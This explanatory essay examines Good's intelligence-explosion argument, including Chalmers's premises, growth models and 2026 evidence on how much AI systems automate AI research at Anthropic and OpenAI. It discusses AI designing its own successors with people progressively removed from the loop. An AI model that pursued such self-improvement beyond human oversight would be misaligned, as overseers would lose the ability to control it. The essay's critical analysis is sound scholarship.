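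More seriously, the calculation treats the megakeynes as a gain, although Good had just said the sign of the machine's value was uncertain. Suppose a working machine brings a gain of one megakeynes with probability *q* and otherwise an equal loss. Its expected value is then (2*q* − 1) megakeynes. If *q* is 0.51, the break-even chance of success rises fifty-fold, to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is still tiny. If *q* is 0.5 or less, no chance of success is high enough to justify spending anything. If the possible loss is ten times the possible gain, *q* has to be above 10/11, about 91 per cent, to justify any spending. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether success would be good for people, and very little on how likely engineers are to succeed.

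Good's best reply would be his opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. If people are likely to die out without it, they have less to lose by taking the risk. But he gives no argument for that claim. Humanity has survived for more than sixty years without the machine, although he never said how early it had to be built.

Good's cost estimates explain why he cared so much about economical design. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost $100 billion. A millikeynes, worth about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, would have covered only about 1/350 of that. In the 1958 lecture he had been more hopeful, suggesting that a machine good enough to design a better one would cost $100 million.

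### Three forecasts

Good first estimated a date in the 1958 lecture, where he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess applied only if people managed it within 100 years, which he considered more likely than not. He was optimistic because electronic parts would be much faster than neurons, and because engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution is wasteful and blind.

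In 1962 Good named 1978, "for what it is worth". That was twenty years after the lecture, so his central date had not changed. But he now expected much more by then, including the explosive development of science and perhaps world government, which might result if American and Russian machines decided to join together.

In the 1965 paper, Good claimed more cautiously that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. He also expected the joint achievements of people and computers by about 1980 to attract large grants for further work, which suggests he no longer expected the machine by 1978.

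The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. One failed forecast proves little, because something with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen four times in ten. But Good's forecasts all relied largely on comparing the number of neurons in a brain with the number and speed of electronic parts. He even suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that some whales might be ultraintelligent because they have about three times as many neurons as a person. Counting parts does not show how to connect or train them. Good knew this and warned that the necessary experiments might be prohibitive without better theory, but his dates seem to make little allowance for the difficulty.

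Good's argument does not depend on the dates he got wrong. He claimed that better machines would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent one, and that could be true even if the first arrives fifty years late or never. The failed dates do undermine his sense of how hard the work would be, which he also relied on for his guess about doubling the cost of a human-level machine.

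## The argument for an intelligence explosion

An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defines it, could probably design a machine better than itself. But the definition does not specify how much better the new machine would be, how long the work would take, or whether the new machine could design a still better one. An explosion depends on all three, so the definition alone does not justify Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow.

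The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing steps. He defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse, and he argues for it from three premises:

1. People will build AI of at least human level.
2. Human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person.
3. AI more intelligent than any person will soon lead to superintelligence.

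Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, but he allows centuries for the first premise. He also adds to each premise the condition that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. War, a shortage of energy or money, a ban, or machines that do not want successors could prevent this. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason for the series to stop early is a lack of will, in people or machines.

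### Building the first machine

Chalmers gives two main reasons to think people can build a human-level machine. The brain appears to be a physical mechanism, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, even if they do not understand how it works. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

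The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it evolves easily. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom raised this problem in a commentary on Chalmers's original paper. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries that has the same main title as the original paper, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should have only a secondary role.

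Chalmers's argument did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

### Extending the method

A human-level machine would not lead to an explosion if nobody could improve on it. Chalmers therefore asks whether people will produce the machine by what he calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he points out that it is not extendible, since people cannot easily improve it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limit, because a more exact simulation only comes closer to the original brain.

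Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning procedure or train systems for longer. Developers used it to build today's foundation models and have repeatedly made them more capable by enlarging them and refining their training. The evidence since 2010 therefore favours this premise, although it does not show that improvement will continue past the human level.

Good tried early on to defend the same premise when he replied to Bowden that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would probably buy ultraintelligence. His best support for this estimate was his 1962 guess that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. But Newton did not far surpass everyone else at everything, so the step from an ordinary person to Newton is much smaller than the step from human level to ultraintelligence. Good also thought that a careless design might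 require ten thousand times as many components as a careful one. Given so much uncertainty about the cost of any machine, he had little reason to expect an ultraintelligent machine to cost at most twice as much as a human-level one.

Copying offers a better answer to Bowden's remark that human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Raising and educating a child takes about twenty years and produces one adult. Once a machine has learned a subject, its owners can copy it for the price of more hardware, and may be able to run it faster than a person thinks. A machine no more intelligent than a person could therefore be well worth building, and a great many such machines might work out how to build a more intelligent one. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed the effects of a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers as early as 1985.

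### One improvement after another

Most of the difficulty lies in the third premise. Chalmers supposes that the first machine more intelligent than any person exceeds its makers by some definite amount. If that machine and each of its successors can design another that exceeds it by at least as much, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. For example, if each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold.

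This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. To show how it might fail, he imagines a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good predicted, but the compounded gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion.

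The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar objection. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes shrinking gains because it sets a minimum size for each step. The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show that real machines would keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument for the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

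His main evidence for it is that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He says Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing's computers were not better than Turing at designing computers. The example shows that a little more ability can matter a great deal in one generation, but not that the gains would pass undiminished to the next.

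Chalmers also makes the thesis easier to accept by weakening it. It need only hold for one type of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also need not concern general intelligence. If machines that are better at programming can create machines that are better still at programming, that one ability could explode by itself. This fits the earlier finding that Good's argument requires a machine good at design rather than at everything. But people care about an explosion mainly for its effects on science, war or happiness, and an enormous increase in programming ability might affect some of these less than others.

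### A teaching explosion

After Chalmers gave a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered him an argument with the same form as Good's. Suppose people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers. There would then "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'", which would leave present-day education far behind.

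Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. People may not know how to train the first superteacher. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another does not necessarily turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits how far the process can go.

A defender of Good can answer that machine design differs from teaching because a designer can replace the brain as well as educate it. That may be true, but this answer relies on facts about machines that are not part of Good's definition. If the definition alone proved that there would be an intelligence explosion, the same kind of definition would also prove that there would be a teaching explosion.

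### Critical size and the ceiling

Good's 1959 idea that mechanical brains would quite suddenly become useful near a "critical size" is a different reason to expect rapid change. The phrase recalls nuclear physics, where a large enough lump of uranium can sustain a chain reaction because each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split.

The comparison clarifies the idea of an explosion but doesn't support Good's argument for one. His critical size is the point at which a machine becomes useful. The point at which each machine can produce a sufficiently better one might come much later, and he gave no reason to think the two points are the same.

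In the 1962 essay, Good mentioned a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. Mechanical engineers face a similar problem with small models. The warning supports the idea that large networks might do things that small ones give no sign of, but it also means nobody can work out the critical size from small networks.

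In the same essay Good called it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that machine intelligence had no "ceiling". If there was one, he thought that the main hope of explosive progress would come from "specially bred men and women", and that these geniuses might then find a way to remove the ceiling.

The ceiling Good had in mind was below the level of gifted people. A ceiling slightly above the best people would also prevent an explosion, and he barely considered that possibility. One of his notes offers a reason to doubt that such a ceiling exists. He suggested that human heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy, and that neurons may be as small as they can be without too much interference in their signals. The limit on head size would not apply to a machine. Chalmers similarly concludes, on more general grounds, that it would be surprising if evolution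 had recently happened to arrive close to the highest intelligence possible.

### A worked example

Suppose each machine has twice the design ability of the one before, so it does the same design work in half the time. Suppose also that the first machine takes a year to design its successor, and that each new design requires *d* times as much work as the previous one. The second machine then has *d* times as much work to do but works twice as fast, so it takes *d*/2 years. The third takes (*d*/2)² years, and so on.

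| Work on each design compared with the last (*d*) | Years taken by the first three machines | Years for ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.0 | The whole endless series takes two years |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.75, 0.56 | 3.8 | The whole endless series takes four years |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | Ability doubles every year |
| 3 | 1, 1.5, 2.25 | 113 | Each doubling takes longer than the last |

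If *d* is 1, the times are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to no more than two years however many machines there are. In a 1996 passage that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky described the same pattern in computing speed. Artificial researchers double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, because the researchers could become faster without becoming more intelligent in any other way.

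No real series would have infinitely many machines, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. But ten doublings, which multiply ability by 1,024, would take just under two years if *d* is 1 and more than a century if *d* is 3. Each generation of machines is equally good at design in both cases. The cases differ only in how hard the next machine is to design, which Good's definition does not specify.

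There is no reason for *d* to stay constant. Designers might quickly make a series of easy improvements, then reach problems whose difficulty grows faster than their own ability. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin but stop well short of any physical limit.

Whether steady doubling counts as an explosion depends on the definition. If *d* is 2, ability doubles every year but never grows without limit in a finite time. That could easily meet Good's 1962 standard of progress far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. Even if *d* is 3, the first few machines would improve quickly by ordinary standards.

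### The continuous version

The same idea can take the form of an equation for steady improvement instead of separate generations:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*r*

Here *I* is the machines' design ability, d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent *r* measures how strongly present ability affects the rate of improvement. It accounts for both the speedup from better designers and the slowdown from harder problems.

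If *r* is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially. The time it takes to double never changes, as with money at compound interest.

If *r* is below 1, ability still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. For example, if *r* is 0, ability increases by the same amount every year, so going from 100 to 200 takes a hundred times as long as going from 1 to 2.

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite ability at a definite date. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, that date is two years after the start. Ability cannot actually become infinite, so some limit must take effect before then. The equation can still be a fair description of the acceleration until that limit takes effect.

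The two models agree if *d* = 2^(2 − *r*), so *d* = 1 corresponds to *r* = 2, *d* = 2 to *r* = 1, and *d* = 3 to *r* ≈ 0.4. People who disagree about the intelligence explosion often disagree about whether *r* is above or below 1, though few put it this way.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Research often becomes harder as a field advances. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020. The regular doubling in the density of computer chips, for example, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad gives falling research productivity as one of his main reasons for scepticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He also expects physical limits to growth and bottlenecks, which are steps that limit the whole process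 however fast the others become.

The chip figures are less damaging to Good's argument than they look. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled roughly twenty times over the period, so an 18-fold increase in the work required means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more work than the last. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the designers' ability, *d* would have been about 1.15, and progress would have accelerated sharply.

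But doubling chip density did not double the ability of human designers, and it might not double the ability of machine designers either. If it takes two doublings of density to double design ability, *d* rises to about 1.3. If it takes five, *d* passes 2 and progress slows down. The crucial question is therefore how much technical improvement it takes to raise research ability by a given amount.

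Thorstad argues that steady gains in performance have often required enormous growth in computing power, as with the ratings of chess programs. This is a serious objection, but it depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so each additional 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about the same factor. Chalmers, who defends the argument, acknowledges a similar problem, which is that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can look like a steady climb on another. Measuring how long a machine takes to do a fixed piece of design work, as in the worked example, avoids this problem.

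In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky objects to using the history of science as a guide. Scientists' tools have improved, but their brains have stayed much the same while their problems became harder. In an intelligence explosion, research would improve the researchers themselves. He looks instead to human evolution, in which our ancestors made large gains in ability without each gain requiring ever more natural selection. He infers that returns to better brains do not fall sharply, at least up to the human level.

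The evolution of human intelligence is relevant evidence, but it is a single case. Evolution selects for intelligence only when it helps animals reproduce, so it may have left many easy improvements unused until intelligence became especially valuable to our ancestors. Much of the human advantage also comes from language and shared knowledge, and it is hard to tell how much comes from each person's brain.

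### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a different argument against the idea in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture, and that a brain is only part of what solves a problem. Exceptionally intelligent people, he wrote, usually don't achieve exceptional things, because their circumstances limit what they can do. On this view, improving a machine's "brain" without improving everything around it would soon stop being useful.

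Some commentators on Chalmers had made related objections. Francis Heylighen feared that artificial intelligence would leave out the body, and Chris Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers answered that designers could include both, by giving a machine a robotic body and contact with other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings as well as its brain.

That rebuts the claim that machine intelligence must lack these things, but it is less relevant to speed. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a factory to make a chip or for a long experiment to finish, so waiting takes up a larger share of its total time. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to expect bottlenecks than as proof that intelligence cannot improve itself.

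### The loop that already exists

Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself. Scientists and engineers build better instruments and computers, which help them build still better ones. He thought this had produced roughly steady progress rather than an explosion, even though the number of scientists had grown enormously. He expected AI to become part of the same process.

Good knew about this loop between people and machines. He quoted Newman's suggestion to him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good saw the loop as a stage on the way to an intelligence explosion, while Chollet saw it as evidence against one.

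The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether Chalmers's conclusion was remarkable, since average intelligence test scores were already rising and culture was already making societies more capable. Chalmers replied that the conclusion is about speed. Scores had been rising by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, an impressive gain but far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a person.

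The present loop also depends on people, which limits its speed. Suppose machines take over 90 per cent of the work of designing AI and do it instantly. People still have to do the remaining 10 per cent at their usual speed, so the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. If machines do 99 per cent, it can become up to a hundred times as fast. The machines' own speed determines the pace only when they can do all of the work. Steady progress while people are still needed is therefore weak evidence about how fast progress would be without them. Finding out how much of the work machines now do requires measuring it in the laboratories.

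### An explosion in software alone

Recent work on the argument replaces the single quantity "intelligence" with several inputs. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. They published the paper through the research organisation Forethought as a rough research note and expressed limited confidence in its conclusions.

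The software loop could move fastest because it doesn't require new factories. A more efficient training method can be used on existing chips as soon as someone has found and tested it. It is unclear whether software improvements alone could speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more of them.

Researchers at Forethought also use the letter *r*, but define it differently from the exponent above. Their *r* is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. The dividing line is still 1. Once AI does all the research, software progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

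In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, also from 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the worked example, an *r* of 1.2 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.8, so each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took a year, ten doublings would take a little over six years instead of ten. The low end of the range corresponds to a *d* of about 5.7, a severe slowdown, and the high end to about 1.2, a rapid explosion. The range is too wide to settle whether there would be an explosion, and the central estimate suggests a fairly gentle one.

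Limited computing power is the main reason for caution. AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and tests of large models use many chips. If the number of artificial researchers doubles while the stock of chips stays the same, some will have to wait to run their tests. Suppose that *r* would be 1.5 if researchers and computing power grew together, and that each contributes equally to progress. If computing power is fixed, research effort grows only half as fast, and *r* in effect falls to 0.75.

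Better researchers might avoid part of this problem by choosing their experiments more carefully or running them on smaller models. More efficient software would also allow more experiments on each chip. But methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one, and Fairthorne pointed out much the same danger to Good. If small experiments don't reliably predict results on large models, software progress will depend on the supply of chips, and the explosion will go no faster than people and machines can build them.

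## Whether AI systems now speed up AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI systems now do. These figures come closest to measuring Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. They concern three easily confused activities: writing code for human researchers, leading research tasks under human supervision, and building a successor without people. AI systems clearly do much of the coding. How well they lead research is disputed, and neither company claims to have a system that can build its own successor.

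### Writing the code

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark report that Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Merging adds a change to the company's production software, so the figure leaves out many one-off scripts. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code.

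This share shows who writes the code, but not how fast the work goes. Anthropic also says that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. People also now struggle to review the extra code as fast as Claude writes it.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then a new model, as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

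There is good reason to discount such answers. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had earlier found that people answering such surveys are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, although they used much weaker systems than those of 2026.

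OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days in its research organisation for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. But running time is an input to research, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding something useful.

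OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. It expects overall progress to lag behind all these figures.

A drop in requests for human help at OpenAI may be more convincing evidence that AI speeds up research. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people, so AI agents were probably answering them.

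### Leading research tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

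The size of the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the code was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed. Comparisons among models and with a person are more informative, because the models and the person all start from the same code. These comparisons show that Claude has become far better than people at one narrow kind of research, in which someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer within minutes.

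Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The researchers measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents devised every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

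Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It favoured the model's step in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

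These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly, so any different suggestion had a good chance of being better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of progress, since both models took the same test, but it does not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

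Anthropic's broadest measure is its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI systems lead, with people supervising only at a high level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a systematic error in how Claude judges work like its own could affect every figure in the series.

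Even if the 26 per cent figure is right, AI might speed up research only modestly. If that share of the work takes 26 per cent of research time, doing it instantly would make research about 1.35 times as fast. AI systems also help with the rest, so the gain could be larger. But Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, according to its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September.

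OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

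OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of it. This measure may understate planning because it counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a decision about what to study takes few words. But the company also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Researchers who did not build the systems have been less impressed. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, and the original researchers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent's work can look finished to its operators and still not satisfy the people who know the question best. Chan and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete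 in hours or days.

Favaro and Clark answer the objection that judgement matters most by arguing that breakthroughs in AI come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, systems with poor judgement could still speed up most of the work. Their account seems right about the past few years, but speeding up that work would leave human judgement as the bottleneck.

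### How strong the loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI already improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is weaker than an intelligence explosion, which they define as ability becoming infinite in a finite time. They test for self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying three numbers and checking whether the result is more than 1.

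The first number, the return to research, is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. Here, algorithms are more efficient if they need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which combines staff and the computing power used for experiments. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives about 1. The researchers at Forethought call this ratio *r*, and Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of it was 1.2.

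To estimate how much better algorithms improve models, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests. Past models suggest that doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. The economists assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would add the same.

The last number is the increase in research effort that comes from one more ECI point, and nobody has measured it properly. The economists therefore calculate how large it would have to be. If it is *x*, the condition is

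1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1

so *x* has to be more than about 0.15. Each additional point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

With a return to research of 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort for the next doubling to come as quickly. If research effort rises by less, progress slows unless the company hires more people or buys more chips. A doubling of efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points, and an increase in research effort of 15 per cent with each point comes close to doubling it over 4.5 points.

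Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's researchers had by then reported a fourfold productivity gain. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point corresponds to a gain of about 9 per cent. Gains of 15 per cent a point would have compounded to more than ninefold.

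Multiplying the three numbers, with 9 per cent in place of *x*, gives a little under 0.6. In this model, each improvement in efficiency eventually leads to another about 0.6 times as large. The gains shrink, much as in Chalmers's example, but together with the original improvement they add up to more than twice its size. AI can therefore speed up AI research considerably without starting an explosion.

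Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4 per cent. The gain also applies only to human work, and research needs chips for experiments as well. The figures also refer to different models, since Anthropic's researchers were asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8.

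However, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the economists think the value of a point has been rising. If the first 8 points had brought no gain and the last 8 had brought all of it, each of the last 8 would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The return to research matters just as much. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the same formula, a return of 1.2 lowers the threshold to 13 per cent and a return of 1.9 lowers it to 8 per cent, so the observed 9 per cent would be just enough at the top of the range. The available data suggest that the loop is too weak, but they are poor, and better data could overturn that conclusion. Companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and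 running AI agents.

Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems of this kind, where answers are easy to check, and they think this will probably produce a series of "growth spurts" that end when the easy gains run out. Like Chalmers, they also allow that this one ability might accelerate alone.

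### After full automation

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They cite Cunningham and colleagues in accepting that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start an intelligence explosion, but add that newer systems are probably getting close.

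Their main calculation is about a later time, when AI systems do all the research. Better algorithms would then directly enlarge the research workforce, because the same chips could run more artificial researchers. They estimate that one leading company's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach that standard at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. If the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

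Many obstacles could slow or prevent this. Training a leading model can now take three months or more, so five weeks would be too short. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train faster, but they don't know how much either would help. They also concede that, on the limited evidence available, an explosion through software alone appears impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

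The paper shows that leading researchers, including senior people at two rival companies, take the possibility seriously. It adds less new evidence than its author list suggests, because the estimates of the return to research come from earlier work and the figures on automation come mostly from companies that employ some of the authors.

### Forecasts of a machine that builds its successor

In a 2025 livestream, Pachocki said he expected OpenAI to have the research intern by September 2026 and a system capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI says that it met the first date, by its own measurements, and it has not changed the second. Fortune (2026) describes the later system as one that could set its own research questions, which people have so far done themselves. Clark went further in May 2026, putting the chance of an AI model fully training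 its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

Most such forecasts extend a trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026, and Anthropic says the length has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would reach a month of full-time work by the middle of 2027 and about eight months by the middle of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite similar extrapolations, which they call tentative. A system that fails half the time still needs someone to notice its failures, which is much harder in an eight-month project than in a short one.

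People outside the companies were more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. Both groups made their forecasts before most of the progress described here, so they might give higher figures now. They were also answering a different question from Clark's, because a model could train its successor without human help and still take as long as people do.

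### What this means for Good's inference

Good inferred from his definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. The findings of 2025 and 2026 support a related claim he did not make, that machines far short of ultraintelligence can do a useful part of the design work. Claude can speed up training code better than a skilled person can, but it is often worse at deciding what to study. The cycle of machines helping to design better machines can therefore begin before any machine meets Good's definition, with people still involved.

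The evidence is much less informative about the explosion, which depends on repeating the design step, as Ord (2026) also notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Nobody has yet observed AI systems complete even one such step without people. The companies have released better models in quick succession, but staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing more than threefold a year. Some of the improvement came from AI systems, but the published figures do not show how much. To find out whether the loop could sustain itself, a company would have to keep its staff and chips constant for several generations of models and see whether the gains got smaller.

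## What would make an invention the last one

Good's claim is about what people "need" to invent after the first ultraintelligent machine. In the introduction to his 1965 paper, he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and declined to guess what principles they would use, so he must have expected many more inventions.

Good doesn't explain why people wouldn't need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, and the word "need" allows at least three reasons. Machines might invent better than people in every field, human inventive work might no longer be worth paying for, or machines might soon solve every problem that has a solution. An intelligence explosion directly supports only the first. The other two also depend on what machines cost, how long experiments take and how fast people act.

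### Better inventors

Inventing is largely an intellectual activity, so Good's definition nearly guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than anyone. Machines that were good only at designing machines could also lead to this through an intelligence explosion, as long as the ability that grew was general. If only programming ability exploded, which Chalmers thought possible, people might still be better at inventing medicines or bridges.

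People would still need to invent at first, even if a machine could do it better than everyone. Good expected the first such machine to be extremely expensive, so there might be only one, and it couldn't work on every unsolved problem at once. People would have reason to keep working on the problems it hadn't reached. They could stop only when there were enough machines to take over that work, which is presumably why Good wanted the first machine to design a cheaper one.

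### Whether human invention would still pay

Suppose a researcher costs $100 an hour and takes ten hours to invent something, for a total of $1,000. A machine that works five times as fast but costs $1,000 an hour would finish in two hours and cost $2,000, so hiring the researcher makes more sense even though the machine is the better inventor. If the machine's price falls to $50 an hour, the invention costs $100, and the researcher can compete only by accepting $10 an hour.

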